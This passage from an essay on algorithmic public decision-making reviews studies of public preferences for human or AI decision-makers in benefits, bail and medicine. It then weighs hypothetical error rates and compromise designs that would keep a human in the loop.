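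Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of options at random to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. About 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers for either pretrial release or bank loans. When one was human and the other an algorithm, they chose the human about 54 per cent of the time for pretrial release and 52 per cent for loans, although neither type performed better on average. For pretrial release, the algorithm became as popular as the judge if its "crime rate", the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, was 8 percentage points lower.

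The respondents' other beliefs make this preference harder to interpret. In the pretrial scenario, about 40 per cent thought that humans are both fairer and better at preventing crime in the real world, and they chose the human 63 per cent of the time. About a third thought the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. Some people may not have believed the performance figures, or may have let their general opinion affect how they read them. An apparent preference for a human as such may therefore be partly a suspicion that the algorithm is worse, even when researchers present the two as equally accurate.

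The preference can be larger than in these two studies. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an earlier experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free stress diagnosis. Forty per cent enrolled when a person would make the diagnosis and 26 per cent when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same.

People can also prefer the machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. They could take a prediction from a statistical model or from another participant, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Nobody's income or freedom was at stake, the task was a numerical forecast, and the human alternative was an anonymous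 participant with no expertise. The result is therefore weak evidence about disability claims, but it counts against the idea that people prefer a human whatever the task.

### What people may be hoping a human will provide

In medicine, a doctor's presence matters a good deal to patients, but so does the quality of the AI. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. They were 33 points more likely to choose one if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's raised the likelihood by about 13 points,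 less than adding a clinician did. But respondents may have wanted the clinician there to catch the AI's mistakes, so the 18 points do not measure how much they valued a person's involvement for its own sake.

In a more direct test of whether people would give up some quality to have a human, *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* reports that patients preparing for surgery preferred a doctor with less accurate information to an AI with more accurate information and no doctor. This finding calls for some caution because the text and the figure caption label the two options in opposite ways. Consultations before surgery also involve talking about fear and risk, and a patient could reasonably accept slightly less accurate information for a better conversation.

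Other studies suggest that people often want someone to be responsible. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* surveyed 596 people in Singapore and found that responsibility had the most influence on their choices (31.5 per cent of the total weight), followed by the AI's explainability (27.7 per cent). Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* consistently wanted a clearly identifiable human decision-maker. However, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which being able to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but which found no evidence that human oversight did.

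If that were the whole explanation, a good appeal process might satisfy people without a human decision. Dong and colleagues partly tested this by telling some of their British participants that claimants could ask for redress if they thought a rejection was unfair. These participants believed it but were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide. They may have wanted a person to make the original decision, or they may have thought an appeal was a slow and unpleasant way for claimants to get money they should already have. No study here gave people everything in the second round of the matching test, which combines equal accuracy with clear reasons, a named person in charge and compensation.

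### What a preference proves

Surveys and experiments like these can show which arrangements people accept, which they consider fair and what reasons they give, but not what an agency owes anyone. If most patients preferred a doctor of their own religion, that would not give a hospital a duty to provide one. Similarly, a claimant's preference for a machine would not show that officials owed her nothing. The strength of Susienka's argument that someone must bear the moral weight of certain decisions does not depend on how many people agree with it.

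Preferences still matter in other ways. An instrumentalist should care if a system makes people too anxious to claim money they are entitled to. Someone who thinks respect depends partly on convention can treat surveys as evidence of what people currently find disrespectful. And if a person can waive the right to a human decision, what she wants determines whether she has waived it, so the agency needs her own answer rather than a survey average.

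### Trusting a check that does not work

*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Laux, Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, argues that adding a human can make people more willing to accept an AI system even if the human improves nothing. People may assume that a doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis can spot its mistakes, explain it and change it, even when the doctor can do none of these things. Even a human with a purely symbolic role can make the process feel more familiar.

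Sele and Chugunova found a similar effect when they let participants adjust the predictions they received. Participants chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often, and their average confidence in their predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was badly wrong. The effect on patients could be larger or smaller, because they would have to trust a doctor they can't observe rather than themselves.

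Misplaced trust is dangerous because it stops people from protecting themselves. A patient might not ask for a second opinion. The woman with the back condition may decide that an appeal is hopeless if she believes an official has studied her file. The agency then receives fewer complaints, takes this as a sign that the system is working, and doesn't fix the fault.

This also makes trust a bad measure of whether oversight works, because an agency could probably raise it by printing an official's name on every letter. A more honest letter would say what the official did, if anything, such as "I read your doctor's report" or "a computer made this decision and nobody has reviewed it". Some claimants would justifiably trust the second letter less.

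### Thirty errors or fifty

Suppose that in every 1,000 decisions the AI alone makes 30 serious errors, such as refusing someone who plainly cannot work, while a process led by officials makes 50. Requiring officials to lead would then result in 20 more serious errors per 1,000 decisions. These figures are invented, and real officials might do better or worse.

A pure instrumentalist would let the AI decide, because that prevents 20 serious errors. But if officials and the AI would both get the same 10 claimants wrong, switching to the AI would spare 40 people from officials' errors but harm 20 whom officials would have judged correctly. The instrumentalist also has to count effects beyond the decisions. Dong and colleagues warn that people may not apply if they fear a false accusation of fraud. If the switch deterred 20 entitled people from applying for every 1,000 decisions, and not applying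 was as bad for them as a wrongful refusal, the AI's advantage would disappear.

Someone who holds a pro tanto requirement has to weigh the extra errors against the human decisions that people would lose. Keeping the officials gives 1,000 people a human decision and costs 20 more serious errors, or one for every 50 people. If such things can be added up, the officials should stay when

w > (50 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.02,

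where w is how bad it is to deprive one person of a human decision, compared with one serious error. So the question is whether depriving someone of a human decision is more than a fiftieth as bad as a serious error. If an error means that a patient dies, that is hard to believe. If it means a two-week delay in a payment that the agency later makes good, it may be reasonable, although people may also have a weaker claim to a human decision when less is at stake.

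On average, respondents in Bansak and Paulson's study would have kept a judge whose decisions led to a somewhat higher crime rate than the algorithm's. That doesn't settle the value of w, because they were judging as members of the public, and most of them would never be the defendant or the victim. Some philosophers would also object to adding up different people's losses. They might say that no number of people who miss out on a human decision can outweigh one person losing her home, in which case the AI should decide even though the requirement has real weight.

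Even if the agency chose the AI, the requirement would still give it a reason to look for a human-led process that makes fewer errors. If better evidence reduced the officials' errors from 50 to 35, the human requirement would lead to only 5 extra errors, and w would need to exceed 0.005.

A person who holds an absolute requirement would keep the officials even if they made 500 errors instead of 50. She could try to reduce the errors by hiring more officials or giving them more time, but she could not let the AI decide alone. Some moral rules work this way. For example, courts should refuse to use a confession obtained by torture even if it is probably true. But the 20 additional people who wrongly lose their income could fairly ask why they should lose it for a rule that exists partly to show them respect. An absolute requirement seems much more plausible for a few decisions, such as criminal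 punishment, than for every benefit claim.

Now reverse the numbers, so that the AI alone makes 50 errors and the human-led process makes 30. All three views recommend the officials.

| | AI alone 30, human-led 50 | 40 each | AI alone 50, human-led 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure instrumentalist | AI alone, unless other effects outweigh 20 errors | Whichever is better in other ways, such as cost | Human-led |
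| Pro tanto requirement | Depends on the weight of a human decision | Human-led, unless it has other serious costs | Human-led |
| Absolute requirement | Human-led | Human-led | Human-led |

The agreement in the last column may not last if the AI improves. The instrumentalist would want to compare the two again after each improvement, and would accept officials who only corrected the AI's output if that also led to 30 errors. The other two would want officials to make the decisions.

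A real agency would also be unsure of its figures. If 30 and 50 came from a single trial with 1,000 decisions in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 37 errors per 1,000. If it were about 3, even someone who gave very little weight to having a human decide might keep the officials.

### A human on request

The agency could let the AI decide by default and have an official decide for anyone who asks beforehand. If 200 of the 1,000 claimants asked, and their cases were no harder than the rest, the AI would make 24 serious errors and the officials 10. The total of 34 is only four more than with the AI alone, and the people who bear the extra risk have chosen it. If people asked mainly because their circumstances were unusual, officials might do better than the AI on those claims.

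This answers the objection that a human requirement imposes a human decision-maker on claimants who would rather have a machine. It also suits the participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, who wanted to be able to opt in or out at any time. It doesn't satisfy people who think a human decision is owed to society as a whole.

Letting claimants ask for a person can still fail those who would have wanted one but never asked. They may not have understood the form, or may have worried that asking would annoy the agency. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the person affected has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. A tick-box gives a claimant little room to do so if she can't tell how the AI will interpret her medical records. The agency could offer every claimant the choice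 in plain language and promise that asking for a person won't delay her claim, but it would have to employ enough officials to keep that promise.

### A human hearing with machine analysis

Alternatively, an official could meet each claimant, hear her account and decide with the AI's analysis in front of him. This option does the most to meet the demand for respect, and it gives the claimant someone to negotiate with. It also partly answers the objection about accuracy, if the official knows when to follow the analysis. The experiments on catching errors showed that he may not, so the agency shouldn't assume that the number of errors will fall to 30.

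At 45 minutes each, 1,000 hearings would take 750 hours, so either taxpayers would pay for more officials or claimants would wait longer. Claimants may mind the wait less than other people expect. In a further American experiment by Dong and colleagues, claimants gave faster decisions about half as much weight as non-claimants did. But someone who can't pay this month's rent would probably prefer a quick decision.

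The official bears some of the burden too. The doctors in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* remained accountable for decisions while relying on systems they did not fully control. People also might not welcome a human working with AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites an experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 American adults trusted a doctor less and were less inclined to seek care when they read that the doctor used AI.

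### Human decisions for liberty and life

A third compromise would require human decisions only where someone could lose their liberty or life-sustaining care, and let machines decide the rest. This would avoid the cost of having officials decide thousands of small claims, and it fits the common view that human involvement should increase with the stakes. An absolute requirement would also be easier to defend if it covered far fewer decisions.

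These are also the decisions in which errors do the most damage. If officials or doctors make more errors than the AI, requiring them to decide will leave more defendants wrongly jailed and more patients wrongly denied treatment. A pure instrumentalist would therefore reserve for humans only the decisions they make better than the AI, which might include some minor ones and exclude some grave ones. The conflict would be smaller if, as Susienka allows, the AI made the predictions and a person made the decision.

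The compromise has a different drawback for people just outside the boundary. The rule would let a machine decide the claim of the woman with the back condition, because a refusal would not take away her liberty or life-sustaining care, even if it led to her losing her home. Extending the rule to cover essential income would help her, but it would also bring back much of the expense that the compromise was meant to avoid.

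The rule also depends on a qualified person being available. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients' strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places with few clinicians. If no doctor can reach a clinic in time, forbidding the AI to decide could leave the patient untreated. Even a strict rule would probably need an exception for that case, with a doctor taking over the decision as soon as one could be reached.
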